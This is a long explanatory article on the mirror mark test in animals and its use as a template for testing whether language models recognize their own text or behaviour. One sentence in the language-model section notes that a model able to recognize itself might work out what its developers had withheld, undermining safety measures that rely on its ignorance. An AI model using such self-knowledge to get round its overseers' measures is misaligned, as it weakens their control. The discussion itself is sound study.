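# Mirror self-recognition in animals as a template for testing AI self-recognition

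## What is the mark test, and why is it applied to AI?

The mark test assesses whether an animal recognizes itself in a mirror. An experimenter marks the animal where it can see the mark only in the mirror, often on the forehead, and watches whether it touches the mark or tries to remove it. If it does so with the mirror present but hardly ever without it, researchers usually interpret this as mirror self-recognition, meaning that the animal responds to the mirror image as an image of itself rather than of another animal.

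The American psychologist Gordon Gallup, who died in July 2026, introduced the test in 1970 in a short paper on chimpanzees. People had already been putting children and apes in front of mirrors for a century. According to Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026), a magazine history of the subject, Charles Darwin compared his infant son's reaction to a mirror with that of apes, and the physiologist Wilhelm Preyer saw his own son's behavior at the mirror as a sign of an emerging concept of self. These observers lacked a clear measure of self-recognition, since a child who smiles at a mirror may not recognize itself. One dated self-recognition to 12 months, another to 21 and a third to 28. Marking the face gave researchers an act they could count. The developmental psychologist Beulah Amsterdam independently had the same idea and put rouge on infants' noses.

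Researchers have since tried the test on apes, monkeys, dolphins, elephants, birds, fish and even ants, and they still disagree about what a pass shows. Some researchers now make similar claims about artificial intelligence, reporting that a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can recognize text it wrote or its own way of behaving. How relevant the animal research is to these claims depends on the details of Gallup's procedure.

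### The 1970 experiment

Gallup was then a new professor at Tulane University in Louisiana, with access to a colony of chimpanzees brought from Africa when young. He used four wild-born preadolescents. Shmuely (2026) writes in *Simian Selves* that each chimpanzee spent two days alone in a small cage, then ten days with a mirror in front of the cage. Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?*, which draws on an interview with Gallup, gives eight hours of mirror exposure a day, or about 80 hours in all. The room was otherwise empty, and Gallup watched through a hole in the wall.

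Gallup kept two tallies of the chimpanzees' behavior, which he later described for a wider audience in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). One counted social responses, which are things a chimpanzee typically does in front of another chimpanzee, such as bobbing, vocalizing and threatening. The other counted self-directed responses made while watching the mirror, such as grooming parts of the body the animal could not otherwise see, picking food from between the teeth, blowing bubbles and making faces. At first nearly all the responses were social. After the second or third day, social responses declined and self-directed ones became predominant. The chimpanzees also became less interested in the mirror itself once they had begun using it to look at themselves.

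Gallup already believed that the chimpanzees recognized themselves in the mirror, but he doubted that his colleagues would take his word for it, so he added a test using marks. After the last day of mirror exposure, he anesthetized each animal, removed the mirror, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear with bright red dye. Once the chimpanzees were awake, he counted how often they touched the painted skin without a mirror, then brought the mirror back and counted again.

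The chimpanzees touched the marks only once without the mirror, and more than 25 times as often with it. They reached for the eyebrow over twice as often as for the ear and spent much longer looking at their reflections than they had in the preceding days. In several cases they inspected or sniffed the fingers that had touched the mark, although the dye had dried long before. These observations are striking, but much of the size of the increase comes from a baseline close to zero, since a little over 25 touches among four animals would be enough to produce it. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, complained that Gallup published only group totals, so readers could not judge how large or reliable the effect was in any one chimpanzee. Distillations reports that all four touched the dye.

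Gallup used the same procedure on stumptailed, rhesus and crab-eating macaques. Their first reactions were also social, and they stayed social. Even after as much as three weeks of mirror exposure, no monkey used the mirror to examine itself or investigate the red dye. Gallup saw this as a difference in kind that separated monkeys from chimpanzees and humans.

Later researchers turned the chimpanzees' progress over those ten days into a standard sequence. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) describe its current form in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*. The animal first responds socially to the mirror and physically explores it. The next stage is contingency testing, in which the animal makes unusual or repetitive movements in front of the mirror, apparently to check whether the image moves with it. A magpie, for example, may move its head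 or whole body back and forth while watching the mirror. The animal then turns to self-directed behavior, and the experimenter applies a mark only after this behavior has appeared.

In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito (2002) use the mark to confirm an impression already given by the animal's spontaneous behavior. They consider it poor evidence of self-recognition if an animal touches a mark but never uses the mirror to look at anything else. They therefore dismiss a well-known experiment in which behaviorists trained pigeons to peck at dots on their own bodies, comparing it to teaching people the answers to an IQ test.

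### What the controls rule out

Chimpanzees often touch their faces for reasons unrelated to the mirror, so a touch on the mark is informative only if the experimenter can rule those reasons out.

The most obvious alternative explanation for touching the mark is that the animal feels or smells it. Gallup chose an odorless, non-irritating dye and tried it on his own skin several days beforehand to make sure he could not feel it. He applied it while the chimpanzees were anesthetized, so they were unaware of being marked, and he chose spots they could not see directly. Anderson and Gallup (2011), in *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, make this a general requirement: the subject must not know that the mark is there until it sees it in the mirror. They rejected a claim of self-recognition in rhesus monkeys that had handled acrylic blocks screwed to their skulls, because a monkey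 can feel such a block without a mirror.

The baseline period without a mirror shows whether the precaution worked. If the dye had itched, the chimpanzees would have scratched at it then. The baseline also measures how often an animal happens to touch that patch of skin. Its weakness is that it always came before the mirror test. Heyes argued that the animals might still have been groggy from the anesthetic during the baseline and livelier by the time the mirror returned, which would have increased touching of every kind. Gallup and colleagues reply that most researchers wait for a full recovery, and that touches cluster just after the mirror appears instead of building up slowly.

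Gallup also anesthetized several comparable chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror and marked their faces with the same red dye. When they first saw a mirror, they behaved as if facing another chimpanzee and did not reach for their own marks. So neither waking from anesthesia with dye on the face nor seeing a chimpanzee with a red brow is enough to make a chimpanzee touch its own brow. The comparison also suggests that the four experimental animals learned to recognize themselves during their ten days with a mirror.

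Researchers later added a sham mark, a control that feels the same as the real mark but that the animal cannot see. They need it most when they cannot anesthetize the animal or when the mark has some weight or texture. Heyes describes an early version from 1988, in which two researchers marked one of a chimpanzee's ears with dye in a solvent and the other with the solvent alone. In the beluga study, trainers drew the real mark on the whales with black lipstick and the sham mark with clear gloss or a marker pen full of water.

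Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008) used a particularly well-controlled design in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*. They put either a colored mark (red or yellow) or a black one on the birds' black throats, and placed either a mirror or a non-reflecting plate in the cage. They tested each bird twice in each of the four combinations. The following list shows what could make the bird scratch at its throat in each case.

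| | Mirror | Plate, no mirror |
|---|---|---|
| **Colored mark** | habit, the feel of the mark, excitement at the mirror, *sight of the mark* | habit, the feel of the mark |
| **Black sham mark** | habit, the feel of the mark, excitement at the mirror | habit, the feel of the mark |

The animal can see the mark only when it has both a colored mark and a mirror. If scratching increases in that condition and no other, habit, the feel of the mark and excitement cannot explain it. In statistical terms, the hypothesis predicts an interaction, in which the colored mark makes a difference when there is a mirror and little or none when there is not. Heyes had asked for the same pattern in chimpanzees, using the unmarked ear and brow for comparison instead of a sham mark. This pattern is now the usual standard for a pass. *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* defines it as more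 touches to the real mark than to a sham mark or a comparable unmarked area, and more with the mirror than without. Sham marks are imperfect, however, and Prior and colleagues thought that their black paper might have been faintly visible against the feathers, which would explain a few scratches in a condition that should have had none.

All these controls guard against a false pass. An animal can also fail because it does not care about the mark. To test for this, Gallup and co-workers (1980) added marks on the wrist or belly, where the animal can see them without a mirror. If it investigates those marks but ignores the one on its face, lack of interest is unlikely to explain the failure. Few studies include this check. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, included it when they used a laser pointer to mark wild baboons in Namibia. They shone the dot on a hand or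 foot to see whether the baboons would touch it. They also shone it on the cheek or ear of baboons that were not facing a mirror, to check that they could not feel the light and to measure how often they normally touched their faces. Without these checks, the number of touches at the mirror would be hard to interpret.

### From a pass to a self-concept

Gallup took his results to show much more than that chimpanzees can use mirrors. In his 1970 paper, as quoted by Shmuely, he called them "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form". A self-concept is a representation of oneself as an individual, to which one can attach new information about oneself. By 1977 he was more conditional, writing that, to the extent that self-recognition implies a rudimentary self-concept, the data show that humans have no monopoly on one.

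Controls such as sham marks and baselines support the inference that an animal touching the mark is using the mirror image as a source of information about its own body. They cannot test the further inference that the animal has a self-concept. Gallup and colleagues argue that it must have one, because an animal has to work out whose image it is seeing, and could not identify the image as itself without already having some sense of self to match it with. Heyes rejects this reasoning and holds that even a clear demonstration of mirror-guided body inspection would not imply a self-concept.

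Gallup had some indirect evidence for his view. Monkeys with some experience of mirrors will see food in a reflection and turn around to get it. They grasp that a reflection corresponds to an object somewhere else, but they don't recognize themselves. Gallup also found that chimpanzees raised in isolation from other chimpanzees showed no self-recognition, which fits an old theory that people form a concept of self by interacting with others. Neither finding is decisive. A chimpanzee raised alone, for example, probably differs from other chimpanzees in many ways.

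Gallup later made broader claims based on the test, including that an animal that passes can think about what others know and may have some awareness of death. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) point out in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* that none of these claims were in the 1970 paper, which covered only self-recognition in chimpanzees and its apparent absence in macaques. The distinction matters because people often cite the test as if the experiment itself had established the broader claims.

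### What a language model is

Similarly, when an AI system treats its own output differently from output that came from elsewhere, researchers have to decide whether to describe this as self-recognition.

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may take several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph.

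The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In the first and longest phase of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. At this stage it can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. Developers then use post-training to make it a better one. They train the model on examples of good answers, then have it produce its own answers and adjust the parameters to make highly rated ones more likely. Post-training gives a chatbot much of its recognizable manner, including its tone, the phrases it often uses and the requests it refuses.

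Training produces what researchers call a policy, a rule stored in the model's parameters that gives the probability of each output in each situation. It is often written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of output *a* in situation *s*. For a chatbot, the situation is the text so far and the output is the next token. For an agent, a model that operates software or moves through a simulated world, the output may be a mouse click or a step to the left. A policy is different from any text or action it produces, much as the bias of a loaded die is different from a single roll, which is little evidence of the bias.

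A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long string of tokens, with role tags to keep the speakers apart. A role tag labels a message as coming from the system (standing instructions, usually from the developer), the user, or the assistant, which is the model itself. A developer can put any text under an assistant tag, including a passage written by a person or by another company's model, and nothing in the input except the passage's wording would reveal the substitution.

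Finally, a model normally has no memory of earlier conversations. Chatting with it doesn't change its parameters, so each conversation starts from the same parameters and a fresh input. Many products now save notes about their users and insert them into later conversations, but the model receives these notes as more text in its input. This makes "did you write this?" an odd question to ask a model. A person can try to remember writing the text, but a model that produced it in another conversation has no record of doing so. It can judge only from the text itself and what its training has taught it about texts of that kind. A chimpanzee at its first mirror is in a somewhat similar position because, as Gallup noted, it has never seen the face in the mirror before. But the chimpanzee can wave an arm and watch what happens in the mirror, and a model can't test a finished page of text that way.

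Researchers have made two claims about self-recognition in AI systems. The first is that a model can tell text it generated from text by other models or by people, an ability called own-text recognition. The second is that a model can recognize its policy, meaning its characteristic way of behaving, for instance by working out which of several agents in a simulated world it controls. Whether either claim is true matters for safety because some proposals depend on keeping an AI system ignorant of what it is, and a system that could recognize its own writing or behavior in what it observes might work out what its developers had not told it.

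## How solid are the results in mammals and birds?

An AI experiment modeled on the mark test has the same weaknesses as the animal results, which are considerable outside the great apes. Most of the well-known passes come from one or two animals each, and the most famous bird result did not replicate. Failures are also hard to interpret, because an animal or a child may ignore a mark for reasons unrelated to self-recognition.

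### Apes, elephants and dolphins

The evidence is strongest for chimpanzees, but many of them fail. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and co-workers published a survey of 92 chimpanzees. According to Prior and colleagues, 21 of these clearly used the mirror to explore their own bodies, and another nine did so weakly. About 75% of young adults, aged 8 to 15, explored themselves, but far fewer of the younger and older animals did. The 75% is the rate of self-exploration, not of passing the mark test. Only about half of the 21 passed that test, and *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* (Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar, 2021) gives the number as nine. Orangutans and bonobos have also passed.

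The elephant result, by contrast, comes from one of the three adult females that Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006) tested at the Bronx Zoo for *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*. Two other elephants had failed an earlier test with a small mirror they couldn't reach, so the team built one almost 2.5 meters square that the animals could explore with their trunks. None of the three made social displays at it. Two tried to climb the wall behind it, apparently to look over the top, and one used her trunk to pull her ear slowly toward the mirror, which nobody had seen her do elsewhere.

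A keeper then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other side. An elephant named Happy looked in the mirror, walked out of view of it and began touching the white cross. She then went back and touched the cross again in front of the mirror. In all, she made 12 touches on or near the white cross and none on or near the invisible one. The other two elephants touched neither. Happy ignored her marks on two later days, and none of the three touched a mark when the team repeated the test after two months.

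Plotnik and colleagues calculate that a 12-to-0 split in favor of the marked side would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. This calculation assumes that each touch was independent. But an elephant that has found something on her head will probably keep touching it, so the 12 touches are closer to one event than to twelve, and a single bout of touching had an even chance of landing on the marked side. The timing is better evidence, because nearly all of Happy's head touching that day came at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it. The team also wanted to apply the visible mark with the mirror covered, to check that she left it alone, but couldn't because each elephant had a companion who might have reached for the mark first. The review *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* rates the evidence for the species as very uncertain because it depends on Happy alone.

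Dolphins can't touch a mark on their own heads, so researchers have to judge self-recognition from how the animals position themselves. In 2001 Diana Reiss and Lori Marino marked two captive bottlenose dolphins with black ink, sham-marked them with a water-filled marker, or left them unmarked. Scientific American's *Dolphin Self-Recognition Mirrors Our Own* reports that they expected marked dolphins to reach the mirror sooner and stay there longer. The dolphins did position themselves to expose the ink in the mirror. But Science News' *Dolphins may seek selves in mirror images* reports that they ignored sham marks at first, then began looking for them after repeatedly viewing real ink in the mirror. Perhaps they had learned that the touch of a marker usually leaves a visible mark. If so, the feel of the marker was enough to send them to the mirror, and reaching it quickly is not evidence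 that they had already seen a mark.

Critics also objected that the observers had to decide which movements were self-directed and which were social. A dolphin that hurries to a mirror after being handled might want the company of another dolphin. In *Through the looking glass*, Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022) designed a test that needs fewer such judgments. They drew a ring around each eye of four dolphins, using yellow dye on one side and transparent dye on the other, and measured how long each eye faced the mirror. Both sides felt the same, and the dolphin could see either ring without twisting its body.

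Three of the four dolphins spent significantly longer at the mirror with one yellow ring than with two transparent ones, although a typical look lasted only about a second and a half. Even without yellow dye, the three males tended to swim counterclockwise, which turned the right eye to the mirror. A yellow ring on the left eye reversed this bias. A yellow ring on the right eye increased looking on that side, but not significantly, since they already favored it. The fourth dolphin hardly used the mirror and instead turned the yellow-ringed eye toward the underside of the water surface, which also reflects. Loth and colleagues could check at only one of the two zoos whether dolphins just like looking at yellow rings. The dolphins there looked no longer at a companion with yellow dye than at one with transparent dye. This is better evidence than the 2001 study provided, but it comes from only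 four animals.

The recent beluga result is weaker. Mildener and colleagues gave mark tests to two of their four whales, Natasha and her daughter Maris. Maris passed none of her 15 tests, and Natasha passed one of the 13 that they could analyze. In that test, the third, she had a mark behind her right ear and kept that side toward the mirror for 85% of her time there. If each test had a 5% chance of an accidental pass, 13 tests would produce at least one about half the time. Natasha had also favored her right eye over her left at the mirror before anyone marked her. And before she first turned the mark toward the mirror, she swam nine laps and pressed the marked spot against the mirror on six of them, as if she could already feel the mark. However, she never turned a sham-marked area toward the mirror in the sham tests.

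Loth and colleagues raise a further problem with one-way mirrors, which researchers often use to film from behind the glass. In pilot sessions, their dolphins could see through such a mirror at close range, and the behavior that other studies call self-directed seemed to be associated with its use. Mildener and colleagues filmed through a one-way mirror but kept the enclosure behind it dark.

### Magpies and crows

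Birds matter to the dispute because they lack a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain that many researchers thought self-recognition required. The magpie and ape lineages split about 300 million years ago, so if magpies recognize themselves, the ability probably evolved independently in birds, in a differently organized brain.

Prior and colleagues tested five hand-raised magpies with colored and black stickers, in eight 20-minute sessions per bird. Two birds, Gerti and Goldie, passed because they directed significantly more actions at the throat when they had both a colored sticker and a mirror. A third, Schatzi, reached for the sticker twice in that condition and never in the others, too few times to be significant. The remaining two had avoided the mirror in an earlier test and showed no sign of recognizing themselves.

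Gerti's behavior is the most persuasive part of the study. In one extra session the experimenters changed her sticker every five minutes, and she worked at the yellow, blue and red ones much more than at the black one. In another set of sessions she averaged five actions toward a colored sticker when the mirror was present and made none when it was absent. She stopped these actions once she had removed a sticker.

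Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014), in *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, followed almost the same procedure with nine jackdaws, also members of the crow family. All nine made some movements that looked like contingency testing, and eight preferred the compartment with the mirror to one with plain cardboard. In the mark test, however, three birds went for the colored sticker with the mirror and four did so with the cardboard. They made 9 such actions in total with the mirror and 12 with the cardboard. Because the birds went for the sticker no more often with the mirror, the mirror can't explain how they noticed it.

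Soler and colleagues suspect that the birds felt the stickers. Throat feathers are sensitive, and birds often bristle them or shake their plumage. Any such movement could tug at a sticker and prompt the bird to remove it, with or without a mirror. Jackdaws bristled and shook more often in front of the mirror than in front of the cardboard, so a mirror could lead a bird to discover a sticker by touch even if it learned nothing from its reflection. The stickers in the jackdaw study weighed about 2.4 milligrams. Prior and colleagues reported a far lower weight for theirs, but did not give the weight of the double-sided tape they used to attach them.

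Touch alone doesn't explain why jackdaws went for the yellow stickers but never the black ones, which should feel the same. Soler and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the colored stickers directly, or that they felt both kinds but objected only to the bright ones. The difference may also be due to chance, since there were so few actions. For future tests, the researchers recommend painting the mark with something like correction fluid, separating the feathers once it dries, and using the solvent alone as the sham mark.

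The black stickers in the magpie study are a weak control for false passes caused by touch, because each bird had so few sessions. Suppose a magpie happens to feel the sticker in one session out of eight and scratches at it many times. Two of the eight sessions combine a colored sticker with a mirror, so the scratching has a one-in-four chance of falling in one of them and looking like a pass. Prior and colleagues' significance test counts each scratch separately, which makes one long episode look like a lot of evidence. If all five birds had one such episode each, two or more would appear to pass about 37% of the time. Touch is a poor explanation for Gerti's result, which she repeated in extra sessions, but a plausible one for a marginal result.

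In 2020 Soler and colleagues repeated the magpie experiment with a larger sample and a very similar procedure. According to Parishar and colleagues, the birds again paid more attention to the mirror than to the plain board, and they directed more behavior at their own bodies in front of it. But most of their actions toward the mark came in front of the board. The best-known evidence of self-recognition in birds now consists of two magpies from 2008, Gerti and Goldie, and a larger group that did not repeat their result, though the replication doesn't prove that Gerti and Goldie were responding to touch or luck.

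Results in house crows have also been mixed. In 2019 Buniyaadi and colleagues reported that four of six wild-caught house crows responded to a colored mark on the throat when they saw a mirror. Parishar and colleagues tested five crows, placing yellow stickers on the forehead and throat and running each condition four times, and none passed. They also had some doubts about the earlier result, because only two of the four successful crows had gone for the mark often, and one of the others had preened heavily at the mirror even without a mark. But the second experiment was not an exact repeat of the first, since the two differed in the weight of the stickers and in how long the birds spent with the mirror and the marks.

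Parishar and colleagues also tested six zebra finches, and two of them show how easily ordinary preening can resemble a pass. With a red spot on its throat, one bird preened its neck 259 times at the mirror, compared with 37 times in front of a board. But it also preened 164 times at the mirror with a black spot on black feathers, which it should not have been able to see. When the red spot was on its head, where the mirror would have shown it just as well, the count was only 33. The second finch had the same pattern. Both birds may simply have been grooming a patch of throat just wetted with paint, and Parishar and colleagues did not count either as a pass.

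Other birds have mostly failed tests of mirror self-recognition. New Caledonian crows, which make tools, can use a mirror to find hidden food but don't use it to examine themselves, and carrion crows have failed the mark test more than once. Clark's nutcrackers are a partial exception. They avoid hiding food when another nutcracker is watching, but they hid it in front of a blurry mirror as if they were alone. They also preened more at a mark when they had a mirror.

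### What three or six animals can show

If one of three elephants tested passes, and the pass is genuine, the pass rate *p* among elephants in general is still uncertain. This uncertainty is usually expressed as an exact 95% confidence interval, which contains every value of *p* that the result does not make implausible. If *p* were at the lower limit, the probability of getting at least as many passes as observed would be only 2.5%, and if it were at the upper limit, the probability of getting no more passes than observed would also be 2.5%.

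If the true pass rate is *p*, the chance that at least one of three elephants passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which equals 0.025 when *p* is about 0.008. The chance that at most one passes is (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)², which equals 0.025 when *p* is about 0.906. So the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The same calculation for the other studies gives the following intervals.

| Animals | Passed | Exact 95% interval for the pass rate |
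|---|---|---|
| Elephants, 2006 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Magpies, 2008 | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| House crows, 2019 | 4 of 6 | 22% to 96% |
| House crows, 2021 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |

The two house crow studies got different results, but their intervals overlap. If all 11 crows had the same chance of passing, the four passes would all fall in the group of six about 4.5% of the time. That is unlikely but possible, so the second study weakens the first without refuting it. Prior and colleagues say that two magpies out of five is in line with the results for chimpanzees. It is also in line with almost any other rate, and they caution that five birds are too few for a firm estimate.

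These intervals treat every reported pass as genuine. One genuine pass is enough to show that a species is capable of self-recognition, so for that question the quality of the controls matters more than the number of animals. Even a small study will often produce a false pass if its test is poorly controlled. If each bird has a 10% chance of a false pass, a study of five birds has a 41% chance of at least one. Parishar and colleagues list 14 bird species that researchers had exposed to mirrors, of which only magpies and house crows were reported to pass the standard mark test without training. One or two false passes would be unsurprising across that many attempts, so the failed replications greatly weaken the evidence for self-recognition in birds.

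### What a failure shows

To pass, an animal has to look at the mirror long enough to learn how it works, notice the mark, care about it and be willing to act. It could fail at any of these steps.

Plotnik and colleagues suggest that elephants may not care about a small patch of paint, because they groom by throwing dust and bathing in mud, which adds dirt to the skin. They explain Happy's later failures in a similar way, noting that chimpanzees lose interest in a mark within minutes once they find that it has no consequences. This is reasonable, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because a first pass counts in favor of self-recognition and later failures don't count against it. Magpies, by contrast, kept removing stickers from one session to the next.

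Gorillas may fail the mirror test because they avoid looking at their reflections. A prolonged stare is a threat among gorillas, and most of those in early studies looked away from their reflections and did not pass. Some gorillas with extensive human contact or an enriched environment have passed. They tend to be less averse to eye contact, so other gorillas might also recognize themselves if they looked for longer. But such an upbringing could also have changed what the gorillas understand, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Animals that depend mainly on smell may have even less reason to study a reflection, and some researchers have designed scent-based tests for them.

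Children provide the clearest evidence that failing the mirror test need not mean lacking a self-concept, because a six-year-old who uses her own name and says "I" and "you" correctly plainly has one. Western children usually begin to pass between 18 and 24 months. In *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition*, Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to 82 Kenyan children aged from 18 months to six years, and only two passed, by Parishar and colleagues' count. Scientific American's *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests* discusses similar failures in Fiji and says these children can probably tell themselves apart from other people.

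According to *Cultural differences in self-awareness* (2012), Broesch and colleagues suggest that these children don't touch the mark because cultures differ in how much autonomy they encourage in children. A child who finds that an adult has put something on her face may not feel free to remove it. Familiarity with mirrors could matter too. *Cultural differences in self-awareness* also cites a comparison in which toddlers from cities in Germany and India passed more often than toddlers from rural India and Cameroon, but city and country children differ in both autonomy and familiarity with mirrors, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

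A more recent experiment indicates that some of the gap is a delay. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a farming community in Vanuatu, and 29% passed. The youngest to pass was 24 months old, and most children were passing by the end of their third year. Several earlier studies stopped at 24 months, which would have missed almost all of these passes. Children who passed were also more likely to show embarrassment or groom themselves at the mirror, so the test seems to measure something about self-awareness in this community.

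Researchers can increase a child's interest in the mark without teaching the child anything about mirrors. The psychologist Jens Asendorpf and colleagues showed children a doll with a spot of rouge under its eye and asked them to help clean it, then put the doll away and ran the standard mark test. More children passed than when the test was given without the doll. Cleaning the doll taught them that a spot on the face is something to wipe off, so at least some of the children who fail the standard test probably recognize themselves but see no reason to act.

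Self-awareness can also be tested without a mirror. Josephine Ross and colleagues gave toddlers of 15 to 18 months a more physical and social test, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The 33 children from rural Zambia did better than those from Scotland and Turkey, the opposite of what you would expect from mirror tests.

Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, adapted a body-awareness task from research on children. An elephant stood on a mat and had to hand an experimenter a stick tied to the mat, which it could do only after stepping off. The elephants stepped off significantly more often than in control trials, where they didn't need to. The task tests whether an animal recognizes its own body as an obstacle, which is a different ability from recognizing its face in a mirror. Unlike the mirror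 mark test, though, it doesn't require the elephant to care about a spot of paint.

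## Do cleaner fish recognize themselves in mirrors?

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*), a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, has the highest pass rate of any nonhuman species given the mark test in large numbers. Kohda and colleagues count 37 passes among 38 fish. The evidence for elephants and magpies comes from only one or two animals each, but all the cleaner fish passes come from one laboratory in Osaka, Japan. Since 2019, critics have proposed explanations other than self-recognition, and the Osaka group has run new experiments to test them.

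### The 2019 experiment

Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) chose the cleaner wrasse for *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* because it finds food by spotting small blemishes on skin, so it should notice a mark. It has no hands to touch the mark with, but like many fish, it rubs itself against rocks or sand to remove irritants and parasites. The researchers treated this scraping as the equivalent of a chimpanzee touching a mark on its body.

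The researchers gave ten wild-caught fish a mirror that covered one wall of the tank. Seven attacked their reflections on the first day, but the fighting stopped within a week. Meanwhile, these fish began making odd, quick movements at the mirror, such as dashing along the glass or approaching it upside down. On the third and fourth days they averaged about 36 of these movements an hour. Each fish had one or two favorite movements, and the researchers never saw such movements toward another wrasse behind clear glass. They interpreted the movements as contingency testing.

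Next they anesthetized the fish and injected a colored, rubbery plastic just under the skin, because a fish's wet, slimy body won't hold paint. This made a brown spot about two millimeters long. Four fish had the spot on the head, but some of them had scraped their faces before they had a brown mark, so the researchers disregarded face scraping. Of the four fish with the spot on the throat, three scraped their throats when they had both a brown mark and a mirror, 37 times in all. None did so with a transparent sham mark, with no mark, or with a brown mark and the mirror covered. The fish also ignored brown spots that the researchers put on the mirror, so seeing a parasite-like spot was not enough to make them scrape.

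Kohda and colleagues' data suggest that one of the three fish that passed had not gone through all the earlier stages, although they write that all three had. The fish that scraped most often, 16 times, is missing from their table of the seven fish that made the odd movements. It was apparently one of three that rarely made them and that the researchers had counted as failures at that stage. If so, a fish can scrape at a mark without the behavior that is supposed to lead up to recognition.

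The researchers concluded that the fish had met the criteria of the mark test, but that this didn't make them self-aware. They thought it simpler to suppose that a wrasse perceives the image as part of its own body. They also insisted that scientists should not treat the same result as self-awareness in an ape and as something less in a fish. One of the researchers, Alex Jordan, said in Sierra Club's *“Self-Aware” Fish Raise Questions About Animal Cognition* that chimpanzees may well be self-conscious, but that this test can't establish it.

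### Parasites, irritation and degrees of self-awareness

Gallup thought the fish might have mistaken the reflection for another fish. In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, he points out that the marks were meant to look like parasites, with which cleaner wrasses have an "evolutionary, hardwired preoccupation". A wrasse might stare at such a spot because it sees food on another fish, and its strange postures might be meant to get that fish to show the spot more clearly. He suggested to National Geographic that even the scraping might be meant to alert the other fish to the parasite on its throat.

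The journal's reviewers disagreed about the 2019 paper, so its academic editor, the primatologist Frans de Waal, wrote an accompanying commentary, *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019). He objected that scraping is a fixed routine in many fish. He would have been more impressed by behavior that never occurs without a mirror, such as researchers have reported in dolphins.

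De Waal also thought that the injection was probably painful or at least irritating. The sham mark showed that feeling an injection was not enough to cause scraping, but it did not rule out that feeling something while seeing a spot could cause it. As a precedent, he cited rhesus monkeys that had blocks screwed to their skulls and used a mirror to groom around the implants. He calls this a "felt mark test" and considers it easier because the sensation helps the animal connect the image with its own body.

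De Waal used the fish to argue that self-awareness comes in degrees. Since Gallup's 1970 paper, many researchers had assumed that a few species have a self-concept and the rest have none. De Waal found it implausible that evolution would produce such a jump, and reactions to mirrors do vary a good deal among species that fail the test. A robin may attack its reflection indefinitely, while cats and dogs soon learn to ignore theirs and some parrots can use a mirror to find hidden objects. From the start, female capuchin monkeys made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflections as with an unfamiliar monkey, so they weren't treating the image as a stranger, though they may not have recognized themselves. De Waal placed the cleaner wrasse at about the level of monkeys, below the apes.

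The gradualist view fits this variety better than simply dividing species into those with and without self-awareness. But de Waal also says that every animal needs a self-concept because, for example, a monkey has to judge whether a branch will bear its weight. That judgment requires the monkey to represent its body and abilities, which is much less than representing itself as an individual. A series of mirror skills from simple to complex doesn't show that representing one's body gradually turns into representing oneself as an individual.

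*Self-Recognition in Animals* (Gallup and Anderson, 2020) concluded that only humans and some great apes had shown convincing evidence of self-recognition. It set three conditions for adding another species: repeated positive results, preferably from different laboratories; a reasonable number of animals that pass; and experiments that rule out other explanations.

### Colored marks, deep marks and marked neighbors

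Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) set out to meet these conditions in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. New members of the laboratory repeated the mark test with eight fish, and six others took it as part of a test of colors. All 14 scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror, and none did so when the mirror was covered. The exact 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is 77% to 100%, much narrower than the intervals for elephants or magpies.

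The six fish in the color test also received green and blue marks, one at a time. None scraped at these marks or spent extra time showing their throats to the mirror. All three colors involved the same kind of injection, so being injected and seeing a spot are not together enough to cause scraping. But the result also supports part of Gallup's objection, because the fish respond only to marks that look like parasites. Kohda and colleagues see this as a matter of motivation, since a blue spot gives a fish no reason to act. They suspect that many other species have failed because researchers used marks that meant nothing to the animals. There is some evidence against this from 2006, when two researchers marked marmosets with chocolate cream, a favorite food, and the monkeys tried to eat it off the mirror.

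The researchers injected six more fish about three millimeters deep, instead of less than one, to see how fish respond to an irritating mark. These fish scraped their throats about 2.5 times an hour without a mirror and 2.75 times with one, so a fish that feels something in its throat evidently scrapes whether or not it can see the mark. The 14 fish with shallow brown marks never scraped in a combined 28 hours without a mirror. Strong irritation is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a sensation too faint to cause scraping by itself might still contribute.

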